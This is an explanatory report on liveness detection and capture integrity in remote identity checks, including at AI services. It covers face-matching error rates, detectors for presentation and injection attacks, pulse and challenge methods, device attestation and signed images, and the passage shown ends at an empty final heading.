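# Liveness detection against AI-generated biometric images, and what it means for identity checks at AI services

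## How a remote identity check works

A remote identity check links an online user to a real person whom the service never meets. The user photographs a government ID and takes a selfie, and software decides whether the two match. Such checks are now standard in banking, government benefits and border control, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). Banks run them largely because of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who a customer is before serving them. Some AI services now run them too. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* both require the user to have the physical ID in hand and, on request, to take a selfie.

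Liveness detection is the part of the check that decides whether the face in the selfie belongs to a living person who is present at that moment. For a long time this mostly meant catching printed photographs, replayed videos and masks. It has become harder now that anyone can use software to generate a picture or video of someone else's face.

### One user, four questions

A hypothetical user, Ruta, wants to switch on a restricted feature of an online service. The service sends her to a page that opens her phone's camera. She photographs her ID card and, if the card has a chip that the app may read, holds the card against the phone. Then she fits her face into an outline on the screen while the phone records a selfie, often as a few seconds of video. The phone sends all of this to a server, which returns a result.

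No employee of the service takes part in the check. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's rulebook for such checks, calls this form "remote unattended" and notes that the service controls neither the place nor the device. Everything the server receives about Ruta comes through a phone that belongs to her or to somebody pretending to be her.

The service therefore has four separate questions to settle:

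1. Is the document genuine?
2. Does the selfie match the photo on the document?
3. Is the person in the selfie live?
4. Did the images come from a real camera?

In July 2025, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* for the European Union's planned digital identity wallet. The goals they name are a live face, an authentic document and a match between the two. They also want systems to detect video that has been fed in to replace the camera's footage.

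A product that does well on one of these questions may do poorly on another. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products on the first three separately, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported very uneven results. Most of the products could match a selfie to an ID photo, some of them well. Results were poor for validating documents and only somewhat better for liveness.

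Identity documents are hard to check remotely because their designers expected the inspector to hold the card. A border guard can feel raised print and put the card under ultraviolet light. A phone camera does not capture the texture or the infrared and ultraviolet response, and a still photograph does not properly show a hologram. According to the survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), software can still examine the layout of the text, the area around the portrait, traces of the printing process and the look of the card material. It can also compare the machine-readable strip with the printed data. Temoshok and colleagues allow such software to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones.

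The chip is much better evidence than the photograph. It holds the cardholder's data under a digital signature from the issuing state, so software can verify that nobody has changed them. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023) notes that the signature proves only that the data are intact. To establish that the user is holding the original document, the service needs a further exchange with the chip, which some passports do not support. The law can also restrict access to the chip. In Germany, according to the two agencies in 2023, only government services could read the personal data and portrait from it. Many checks therefore use the photograph instead.

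### From a face to a number to a decision

To compare Ruta's selfie with her ID photo, a neural network turns each picture into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Lists of 512 numbers are common. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would be useless because they differ in lighting, angle, age and probably hairstyle.

The network learns to do this indirectly, by being trained to name the person in each of a large set of labelled photographs. One public collection holds about 42 million pictures of two million people. To succeed, the network has to produce similar internal values for different pictures of the same person, and different values for different people. Engineers then discard the final layer, which assigns the names, and keep the output of the layer before it, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes. That output is the template, and it works even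 for people the network has never seen, such as Ruta.

The usual way to compare two templates is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For templates a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result lies between −1 and 1. With toy templates of two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a very close match. Replace the second with (−0.8, 0.6) and the result is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. (All three have length 1, so the division changes nothing.)

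The operator needs a threshold to turn the similarity score into a decision. If the threshold is 0.35 and Ruta's two pictures score 0.62, the software reports a match. If they scored 0.30, it would reject her. Two error rates describe how well a threshold works. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it.

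Engineers set the threshold by first choosing the false match rate they can tolerate. They then run the matcher on a large number of pairs of different people and rank the scores. With a million such pairs and a target of one in 10,000, the hundredth-highest score becomes the threshold. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate no higher than that, and want the matcher to reject no more than one genuine pair in 100. Good matchers meet both requirements easily. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites US government tests in which one matcher, with a false match rate of one in a million, rejected 0.34% of genuine pairs on visa photos and 0.88% on border photos.

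Published error rates can be too low, though. Dai and colleagues removed from a test set the people who also appeared in the matcher's training pictures. With the matcher unchanged, the false non-match rate rose 3.6-fold at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9-fold at one in a million. Training teaches a network to separate the people in its training set, so when those people are also in the test, the highest scores between strangers are too low, and so is the threshold set from them. An operator who adopted that threshold would let in more strangers than intended.

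A bigger limitation for this report is that none of the strangers in these tests is trying to look like the cardholder. One in 10,000 is the chance that a random person passes as Ruta, and it doesn't measure how often a forgery of Ruta's face would pass.

### Why a matching face may not be a live one

The matcher receives a picture and returns a template. If someone holds a good print of Ruta's photograph up to the camera, the template will be close to hers, because the print shows her face. Training makes this worse, in a sense, because the network becomes accurate by learning to ignore lighting, camera quality and background, where signs of a print or a screen might appear. A high score is therefore evidence of whose face is in the picture, but not of how the picture was made. Temoshok and colleagues also point out that comparing faces does nothing to stop forged images.

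Conversely, a stranger who sits in front of the camera with Ruta's stolen ID card should pass liveness detection, because they are a live person, but fail the face match. A service needs both results for the same images, taken in the same session.

Generative models make this gap matter so much. A generative model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of pictures, or other material, until it can produce new examples of the same kind. Given a written description, a reference picture, or both, it produces an image or video that no camera recorded. The result is a synthetic image, whether the model made the face from nothing or altered a real one. Making a convincing fake once required someone who could retouch photographs or sculpt a mask. Now a user can make one by giving a trained model a sentence or a snapshot.

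In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults to sort 20 pictures each, drawn from a mix of real photographs and portraits made with two mainstream image generators in July 2025. Participants got 85% right on average. Among those using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points over four decades. Other papers report worse performance. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), observers can no longer tell generated portraits from photographs, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put human detection of deepfakes near chance. The findings differ partly because the studies used different participants and pictures. Kim and Kim's participants also knew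 that some pictures were fake, and image generators have had more than a year to improve since the portraits were made. Even at 85% accuracy, a human reviewer relying on sight alone would misjudge about one picture in seven.

A false image can reach the service by two routes. In a presentation attack, somebody shows a working camera something false, such as a print, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, somebody replaces the camera's output with other images, so nothing false appears in front of the camera, which may not record anything. A synthetic image can be used in either attack, shown on a screen held up to the phone or inserted into the data that the phone sends.

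In 2023 ANSSI and BSI classed a manipulated video filmed from a screen as an injection attack, but by 2025 they classed it as a presentation attack, which is now the usual meaning. The distinction matters because the defences differ. Software that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen won't find either if the attacker injected the images without using paper or a screen. To defend against injection, a service needs capture integrity, meaning assurance that the images came unaltered from a real camera during the session. This is why the fourth question is separate from the third.

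### Two ways for a liveness check to be wrong

Liveness detection usually ends in a score as well, this time for how likely the sample is to be genuine, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. It can go wrong by accepting an attack or by rejecting a real person. Researchers measure the two separately:

attack acceptance rate (APCER) = attacks of one type that the check accepts ÷ all attacks of that type

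genuine rejection rate (BPCER) = genuine samples that the check rejects ÷ all genuine samples

The abbreviations stand for "attack presentation classification error rate" and "bona fide presentation classification error rate". "Genuine" here means only that the sample came from a live person in front of the camera. The matching step checks whether it was the right person.

Suppose a laboratory presents 1,000 printed photographs to a liveness check, and the check accepts 30. The attack acceptance rate for prints is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. The laboratory also asks genuine users to take 10,000 selfies, and the check rejects 200. The genuine rejection rate is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%.

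The definition is limited to attacks "of one type" because an average across types can hide a weakness. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing these systems, gives an example in which two systems face ten types of attack. One catches every attack of nine types and misses every attack of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other catches 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets past it every time. Testers therefore report a rate for each type separately, and the standard warns that error rates measured on one set of attacks cannot be assumed to hold for another. A 3% rate for prints does not show how the same check would do against a silicone mask, or against a synthetic video from a generator that appeared last month.

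Both rates also depend on the threshold. Written as in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), the attack acceptance rate is the probability that an attack scores at or above the threshold, and the genuine rejection rate is the probability that a genuine sample scores below it. Raise the threshold and fewer attacks get through, while more real people fail. Continuing the example with invented numbers:

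| Threshold | Attacks accepted, of 1,000 | Attack acceptance rate | Genuine samples rejected, of 10,000 | Genuine rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 8% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 600 | 6% |

All three rows describe the same software, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either a 1% attack acceptance rate or a 0.5% genuine rejection rate. A buyer who saw only one of those numbers would learn very little. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. To lower both, the developer has to build a check that better distinguishes live faces from false ones.

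The rates apply to each attempt, and services commonly allow several. With three attempts, nearly everyone whose first selfie was too dark, like Ruta's, will pass. An attacker's chance of passing also rises, from 3% to almost 9% if the attempts are independent.

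## How software judges whether a face is live

Liveness checks differ mainly in what the phone records. Some use a single selfie, while others use a video to measure how the face moves or how its colour changes with the heartbeat. A check may also prompt the user to turn their head, or flash coloured light from the screen and measure what the face reflects. Some phones have sensors that measure the shape of the face directly. Each method assumes that a fake face differs from a real one in a particular way, and generative models have weakened some of these assumptions more than others.

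### Judging a single picture

The easiest check for the user requires only one selfie. Ping Identity's product works this way, according to the company's *PingOne Verify and face verification*. A neural network examines the picture for inconsistent lighting, distorted pixels and the marks that screens and printed pages leave, then returns a liveness score. The assumption is that a false face reaches the camera through a physical object that leaves traces, such as a sheet of paper, a screen or a mask.

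*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists the main signs that a camera is seeing a printed photo or a screen instead of a live face. "Anti-spoofing" is a common research name for liveness detection. Paper has its own texture. A screen produces moiré, the wavy bands that appear when the camera's pixel grid overlaps the screen's. A flat surface also lacks depth and reflects light differently from a face.

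Nobody writes these traces down as rules. Engineers collect pictures of real faces and of attacks, label each one, and train a network to separate them. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used a simple version of the method. They started with an encoder, a network that had already learned from a very large general collection of pictures, and let it turn each face into a list of numbers, h. A final layer then computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability that the face is genuine:

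z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

During training, the software computes a penalty for each picture, −log p if the face is genuine and −log(1 − p) if it is an attack, where p is the software's estimate of the probability that the face is genuine. A genuine selfie gets a penalty of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1. The software adjusts its weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection several times. Lorenz and colleagues trained only the final layer, which has a few thousand weights at most. Other developers also adjust the encoder.

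The software can lower its penalty by using any difference between the two groups of pictures, even one unrelated to whether a face is live or to attacks in general. If a laboratory made all its prints on one printer, the software can use the texture of that printer's paper. If the laboratory filmed the attacks and the real faces under different lamps, the software may be able to use the lighting.

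The collections are also small. Four public ones, the newest from 2017, dominate this research, and they consist mostly of prints and screen replays. The pictures are frames from videos, up to 20 from each, so the 3,196 training pictures in the smallest collection come from only about 160 videos, and a network with millions of weights can easily learn the peculiarities of so few.

### Familiar and unfamiliar fakes

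Researchers test for this by training a detector on one collection and trying it on another, which a different laboratory made with different cameras, printers and screens. They usually report the half total error rate (HTER). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, define it as the average of the two ways to be wrong:

HTER = (share of attacks accepted + share of genuine samples rejected) ÷ 2

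A detector that accepts 12% of attacks and rejects 4% of real people has a half total error rate (HTER) of 8%, the average of the two. Random guessing gives 50%. The HTER doesn't show how the errors are split, since 1% and 15% also average to 8%. Some papers instead report the average classification error rate (ACER), which averages the attack acceptance rate (APCER) and the genuine rejection rate (BPCER). The HTER and ACER can differ when a test mixes several types of attack, because the standard defines the APCER for one type at a time.

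Lorenz and colleagues trained 24 general-purpose encoders and two specialist detectors on each of the four collections in turn, and tested each on all four. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, used the same collections but also retrained part of each encoder. Both report ACER:

| Detector | Familiar collection | Unfamiliar collections | Tested by |
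|---|---|---|---|
| Small network built for liveness detection | 3.4% | 43.1% | Lorenz and colleagues |
| Very large general encoder, only final layer trained | 1.6% | 32.0% | Lorenz and colleagues |
| Small general encoder, only final layer trained | 12.6% | 31.6% | Lorenz and colleagues |
| General encoder, partly retrained | 0.4% | 19.8% | Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues |

The specialist did worst of the four on unfamiliar data. When trained on one particular collection, it made no errors on that collection's test pictures, but its error rates on the other three were between 47% and 61%, which is no better than guessing. A developer who had tested it only on the first collection would have missed this failure.

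Retraining part of a general encoder helps a lot, but a 19.8% error rate is still about 50 times the rate on familiar data. In both papers the threshold came from the training data, which is realistic because an operator has to fix the threshold before seeing future attacks. Scores on new data may all be higher or lower than those on the training data.

More varied training data helps too. Feng and colleagues trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. They also added simulated moiré and print colours to some training pictures and pasted patches of real faces into some of the fakes, so that the network had to find local traces. Their detector averaged an HTER of 7.63%. When trained on only two collections, it had HTERs of 8.29% and 12.11% on the other two, compared with about 15% for the best earlier methods. These figures somewhat understate the errors to expect in practice, because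 Feng and colleagues set the threshold on the test pictures, at the point where the two error rates were equal. An operator can't do that without labelled examples of future attacks.

### What changes when the fake is synthetic

A synthetic face on a screen held up to the phone carries traces of the screen. A detector trained on that kind of screen may catch it, however realistic the face is. An injected image has no such traces. Ping Identity acknowledges that its liveness detection does not cover digital manipulation that needs no physical medium, and the company runs a separate check for injection.

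Researchers have responded by training detectors on physical and digital fakes together. *UniShield* (2026) builds on a collection of 28,706 videos, of which only 1,800 show real faces. The rest cover two types of physical attack and twelve types of digital attack. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) uses part of a newer collection with 54 attack scenarios, 40 of them digital. A detector trained this way can learn the traces that generators leave in an image, such as faulty blending around the edge of a swapped face. But these traces are specific to particular generators, so the old problem returns whenever a new generator appears.

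Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tested detectors on morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that either can pass as the person in an ID photo. Several of the morphs came from generative models. The best detector had an ACER of 4.9% on unfamiliar collections of morphs, compared with 19.8% for prints and screens. However, the training and test collections used many of the same morphing techniques, so this lower error rate may not hold for new forgery methods. They cite earlier work in which detectors tuned to one morphing technique did poorly on others.

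### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Such models have learned from far more varied material than any collection of attacks contains, which helps them detect unfamiliar fakes, but only after further training for the task.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues first tried 16 openly available models without any such training. They gave each model a face and asked for a score between 0 and 1, where 1 meant a real person. The best had an average error rate of 31.1%, and several were at or near 50%. One model had an error rate of 9.2% on one collection and 47.3% on another. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger and already beat young adults at spotting AI-generated portraits, but that is a different task from detecting that a camera is pointing at a sheet of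 paper.

They then trained one of the better models on 55,534 questions and answers about a single collection of attacks, along with general descriptions of faces. Some questions asked whether the picture was an attack, others whether the attack used paper or a screen. The error rate fell to 3.2% on that collection. On the three collections the model had not trained on, it was 8.3%, 16.2% and 26.6%. The average across those three was 17%, down from 28.5% before training.

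It isn't clear that the language part explains the result. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also partly retrained 30 image encoders, with no language model attached, on the same collection of attacks. Across all four collections, the vision-language model had an average error of 13.6%. Three of the 30 encoders had lower errors, the lowest being 9.1%. The comparison favours the encoders a little, because with 30 of them some are likely to score well by chance, but it suggests that a good image encoder supplies much of the benefit.

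Zhang and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu, argued instead that language models detect coarse clues, such as the border of a screen, but miss fine ones, such as the texture of its pixels. They therefore gave a model access to older image-analysis tools. The model gives a quick first answer, then uses a tool and, after receiving the result, may use another before giving a final answer. One tool enlarges part of the face, and others measure repeating patterns, texture or edges. On its own, the model tends to pick the pattern tools for prints and screens and the edge tools for masks. To train the model, Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write worked examples for about 16,000 pictures, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the use of varied tools.

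Researchers trained the detector on one large collection and tested it on eleven others, some with kinds of mask missing from the training data. Its average HTER was 7.54%, compared with 11.30% for I-FAS, an earlier vision-language detector, and 21.08% for an ordinary image network in the same test. Much of the gain comes from the tools, since a version that could only enlarge the picture averaged 10.63%.

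The HTER varied widely around that average. It was zero on one collection of prints and replays and 18% on a collection of highly realistic masks. I-FAS did better on three of the eleven collections, narrowly on two and clearly on the third, with 4.0% against 8.4%. I-FAS's results also depended heavily on the test. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, where detectors were trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, its error rate averaged 1.33%, well below the 7.63% of their own detector. On the eleven collections, which had more varied attacks, its error rate was more than eight times as high.

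Trained vision-language detectors generalise better than the specialist networks of a few years ago, but an HTER of 7.54% is still high for a service that attackers can try repeatedly. If the two error rates are equal, about one attack in 13 succeeds on the first attempt, and about one in five succeeds within three independent attempts. The models also take a lot of computation to run. I-FAS has about 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for the detector of Feng and colleagues.

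### Motion and pulse

A video shows how a face moves, which a single picture cannot. When a real head turns slightly, the nose shifts across the picture more than the cheeks do because it sticks out towards the camera. On a flat print, everything shifts together. Software can track the same points from frame to frame, compare their movement with that of a solid head, and return a score. This method assumes that the fake is flat or moves stiffly, which is true of a photograph but not of a good synthetic video. Researchers therefore looked for a sign of life that video generators were not designed to imitate, and chose the pulse.

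Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so skin colour changes very slightly with every heartbeat. People cannot see the change, but ordinary cameras can record it, and measuring it this way is called remote photoplethysmography. The software first lines up the face across all frames, so that movement does not look like a change of colour, and averages the colour over the skin. It then keeps only changes that repeat 0.7 to 3 times per second, the range expected of a heartbeat, and finds the strongest rhythm among them. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second is a pulse of 72 beats per minute.

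Earlier detectors of deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a face, relied on the absence of this rhythm. According to *pyVHR*, a paper on software for measuring pulse from video, researchers expected face-swapping to disrupt most signals from heartbeat, blood flow or breathing.

Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin tested that assumption in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025). They filmed twelve people talking, reading and chatting in a studio. For some participants, they also recorded the heartbeat with an electrocardiogram and a pulse sensor on the skin as a reference. They then trained models to swap faces between pairs of participants and produced 858 deepfakes, plus another 32 with real-time face-swapping software. Each deepfake had a "driver", the genuine video that supplied the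 head movements and expressions.

The deepfakes carried the pulse of the driver, the person whose facial movements they copy. In genuine videos, the pulse that the software measured differed from the sensor reading by 1.80 beats per minute on average. In the two sets of deepfakes, it differed from the driver's true pulse by an average of 1.85 and 3.24 beats per minute. The heart rate over the course of a deepfake also rose and fell with the driver's, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first set and 0.89 for the second. The signal was weaker in the fakes than in the originals, but still measurable.

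This rules out the simplest pulse test, in which any plausible heartbeat counts as evidence of a real face. It also casts some doubt on the good results of earlier detectors. Seibold and colleagues cite an older study in which a detector worked better with colour changes of 4.68 to 15 cycles per second than with those in the range of a human heartbeat. No heart beats that fast, so the detector must have been using noise or other side effects of the forgery. Its developers had also trained it on older, poorer fakes.

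A face swap begins with a video of a living person, so the study's result doesn't show whether a video that a model generates from scratch would have a believable pulse. The recording conditions were also much better than those of a selfie, with an industrial camera, even white lighting and participants who sat still. The software measured the pulse over ten seconds of video, and when that was cut to five, the spread of its errors tripled, from 1.39 to 4.15 beats per minute. Selfie checks often record for only a few seconds, so the pulse is a poor signal there whether the face is real or fake.

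Seibold and colleagues suggest examining how blood flow varies across the face, since a pulse carried over from another person's video may not follow the pattern of real blood vessels. An early experiment with maps of this variation gave an area under the curve of 87.4%, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random genuine video above a random fake. Guessing would give 50%. The experiment used a subset of their own recordings, so how well the method works on unfamiliar data is also an open question.

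### Prompted actions and coloured light

Another way to use video is to make part of its content unpredictable. Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, has a product that prompts the user to blink, turn their head or move their mouth, and checks that the actions happen in the right order. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published a design for financial institutions in which the user moves their nose to a random position on the screen. The software gives a pass or a fail on each of these points: there is exactly one face, it is central and at a suitable distance, the nose reaches the target, and the head rotates as a solid object would.

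Checks that prompt the user to move rely on an attacker being unable to supply the requested movement in time. A printed photograph can't move, and a recorded video shows only earlier movements. Four actions can be ordered in 24 ways, so a recording of one sequence would rarely match a random prompt. Synthetic video undermines these checks more directly than it undermines the search for paper or moiré, because software can now animate another person's face with an operator's movements in real time. Ping Identity cites deepfakes as a reason not to rely on prompts.

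Reflected coloured light is harder to imitate, at least in principle. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* describes a check in which the user moves their face into an oval and holds still while the screen shows a series of colours. The video goes to a server, which returns a confidence score. Megvii says that in its version, the phone emits random colours, the camera captures the light that the face reflects, and the software compares the two. A video made before the session won't contain the right reflections, because nobody knew the colours yet.

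In July 2025, AWS added a setting to Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness that uses head movement alone and takes three seconds less than the one that combines movement and light. It still described the combined setting as the most accurate (*Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness launches accuracy improvements and new challenge setting*, 2025).

The academic benchmarks can't show how well either method works against synthetic video, because they consist of pictures and videos recorded in advance. These cannot respond to a prompt or reflect a colour that the software chooses during the test. Testers have to attack a working product to measure these checks, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of products and much less from papers like those above.

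### Depth and infrared sensors

Some phones measure the shape of the face instead of inferring it from a colour picture. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and uses their positions to make a depth map, which records how far away each part is. It also takes an infrared image. Neural networks compare the map and image with the owner's stored data to determine whether to unlock the phone. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, prints and two-dimensional digital photographs lack the depth information that the system uses.

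Better image generators do little to weaken this assumption, because a synthetic face on a screen is as flat as any other picture. A mask does have depth, so Apple uses an additional neural network trained to recognise attempts with photos and masks. The sensor also captures its images in a varying order and signs them digitally, which makes it harder to substitute other data.

Online services get little direct benefit from these sensors. Many laptops and phones lack them, and Face ID data never leave the device. Face ID can confirm to the phone that its enrolled user is present, but it doesn't give the service a face to compare with the photo on an ID card. For that comparison, the service usually depends on an ordinary colour selfie or video, and on the phone to send what its camera recorded.

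## How a service checks that the images came from a real camera

A liveness detector analyzes only the images that reach the server. Even if it never made a mistake about them, an attacker could pass by injecting a genuine video of Ruta's face in place of the camera's output. The video would show a living person, but Ruta would not be there. A synthetic video could also pass if it were good enough that a camera might have recorded the same file, because software that analyzes only the images must give identical files the same score, whatever their origin.

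Injection also avoids the quality loss from filming a screen. Carta (2025), who edited the European standard for testing defences against injection, notes in *Injection attack* that an injected file arrives almost as good as the original.

### From the sensor to the server

When Ruta takes a selfie, the camera's sensor turns light into numbers, and the phone's image processor turns the numbers into a picture. The operating system passes the picture to an app or browser, which sends it to the server. False images can enter at any of these stages.

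Encryption protects images as they travel over the internet, and NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the US rulebook by Temoshok and colleagues, makes it mandatory. But encryption doesn't help if the images were already fake when the phone encrypted them. According to *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), existing operating systems cannot verify that a camera is authentic. An app that requests the camera receives images from whatever the system lists as a camera.

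At the outset, the service can trust only its own server. The defences below try to extend that trust towards the sensor, some further than others. NIST requires services to take technical measures, such as looking for software cameras, to gain confidence that a real sensor produced the images. It recommends, but does not require, that they authenticate the sensor or obtain a signed statement from the device. Liveness detection also helps, since injected images still have to pass it, but NIST considers it insufficient alone.

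### Signs of a software camera or an altered phone

Services look for software cameras, which are programs that other programs treat as cameras. They also look for programs that imitate a whole phone and for phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. AWS excludes software cameras and altered phones from its liveness check.

Such a sign is a reason for suspicion, but its absence proves little, because the software that looks for it runs on a device the attacker controls. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for Face liveness detection* warns that a sophisticated attacker could alter the app itself, which would make its result worthless.

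Published error rates for this kind of defence are rare. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, give some for a system built by their employer, Verigram, which sells identity checks. They collected 30,000 genuine browser sessions and 2,812 in which a software camera supplied prepared images or a live face swap. In each session, a web page sent the camera a series of requests and recorded its responses. A model then learned to tell real cameras from software ones by the responses alone, without the picture. On sessions held back for testing, it ranked a random real camera above a random software one more than 90% of the time, but the results at fixed thresholds were much less encouraging. The last two columns apply the rates to an invented 1,000 attacks and 100,000 real users:

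| Software cameras accepted | Real cameras rejected | Attacks accepted, of 1,000 | Real users rejected, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 100 | 14,600 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 10 | 68,300 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 1 | 91,700 |

Even with the loosest threshold, only 900 of the 15,500 rejected sessions would be attacks. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. More sensibly, they advise keeping the threshold loose and letting other defences catch the attacks that get through. They also report better results with more training data, but give no numbers.

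The model could perform worse in real use than in the test. Windows computers supplied 42% of the attack sessions but only 7% of the genuine ones, so the model may have learned in part to recognise the type of computer. If so, it would reject honest Windows users more often than other honest users. The training and test sessions also came from the same collection, and detectors can do badly on unfamiliar data, as the previous section showed. This defence shuts out anyone who uses a software camera for a harmless reason, such as blurring the background in video calls.

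### Signed statements from the device

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its own state. It uses digital signatures, as the chip in an ID card does. Secure hardware in the phone holds a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that private key. In outline:

1. The server sends the phone a random number.
2. The secure hardware signs a statement that includes the number and facts about the phone, such as whether it started with approved software and which app is asking.
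3. The server, or the phone maker's server on its behalf, checks the signature and the certificate for the key.

Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old statement.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels of result. "Basic" means the check ran on a physical Android device, though its operating system may be unverified and the device may be relaying requests for something else. "Device" means a certified phone that started with the manufacturer's approved software. "Strong" also requires security updates from the last year. Apple's equivalent, App Attest, lets a server confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of an app. Apple's *DeviceCheck* states that App Attest cannot reliably identify a device with a compromised operating system.

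A good result is evidence that an unaltered app is running on an unaltered phone. Such an app would normally take its pictures from the phone's own camera, but the service has to infer this because the signed statement covers the phone and the app, not the images. The camera may also be pointing at a screen.

Attestation excludes people with old phones. When Google added the requirement for recent updates in May 2025, it estimated that "strong" results would fall by about 14.5%. Its stricter rules for the "device" level reduced those results by only about 0.4%. Many of those who lost the "strong" result presumably own working phones that the manufacturer no longer updates. Google's attestation service also requires Google Play software, which some Android phones lack. Google suggests asking users with less trusted devices for extra verification. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest*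 (2026) similarly advises developers to weigh the risk before blocking anyone.

### Signing the picture at capture

A phone can also sign the picture itself. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo from the built-in camera app, using keys held in a security chip. Lynch and Hanna point out that the result still depends on an intact, up-to-date app and operating system. A fake image inserted before the signing step would receive a valid signature.

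To close that gap, the signing has to happen nearer the sensor. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes encrypting the image on its way from the sensor to an isolated part of the phone's processor, which signs it before any other software can touch it. In Apple Reference Images, the sensor does the signing. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), each sensor creates its own pair of keys during manufacturing, and Apple certifies the public one. At capture, the sensor computes:

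signature = Sign(sensor's private key, raw pixels + digest)

The digest is a short code calculated from the time and other details of the capture. The phone's secure chip then signs a code calculated from the sensor's signature, which ties the sensor to the phone. Changing even one pixel invalidates the signature, but raw pixels need processing before people can view them, and processing changes them all. Apple's servers therefore check the signatures, process the image, check whether the keys have been revoked, and have the finished picture signed.

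A camera's signature on an image is the strongest evidence of capture integrity described here, because it links the pixels to a particular sensor. The signature doesn't establish what was in front of the lens, which could have been a screen, so the service still needs liveness detection.

Signing can also fail. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a flaw allowed Nikon cameras to sign false images, and that Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, online tools still accepted the signatures because they did not check whether the certificates had been revoked.

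For now, a service that required signed pictures would turn away almost everyone, because few phones can make them. The Google and Apple systems also produce still photographs, while many selfie checks record video. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes secure signing as fairly tractable on current phones but especially hard on PCs, where the user has administrator access and can interfere with the software.

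### Challenges tied to one session

The prompted movements and coloured lights described in the previous section also help against injection if the server picks each challenge at random and accepts the response only in that session, within a short time. A correct response is then evidence that the video is new.

The evidence is stronger when there are more possible challenges. Four actions have 24 possible orders, so an attacker with one suitable recording and three attempts has a 12% chance of a match. If the screen instead flashes six times, each time in one of five colours, there are 15,625 possible sequences, and the chance falls to about 0.02%.

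These figures apply only to recordings, not to faces animated in real time, so a correct response to a challenge does not prove that a camera recorded it. Challenges still make the attacker's work harder. ANSSI and BSI (2023) recommend them partly because they can cause visible glitches in a manipulated video. That benefit will probably shrink as real-time generators improve.

Challenges exclude people who cannot make the movements and some people whose equipment or lighting is unsuitable. AWS requires a screen of at least four inches and, on a desktop, a webcam mounted on top. It suggests a confidence threshold of 80 or 90 out of 100 to guard against sophisticated injection, but 50 or 60 outdoors. Sunlight can overwhelm the coloured reflections and cause more real people to fail.

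### Comparing many sessions

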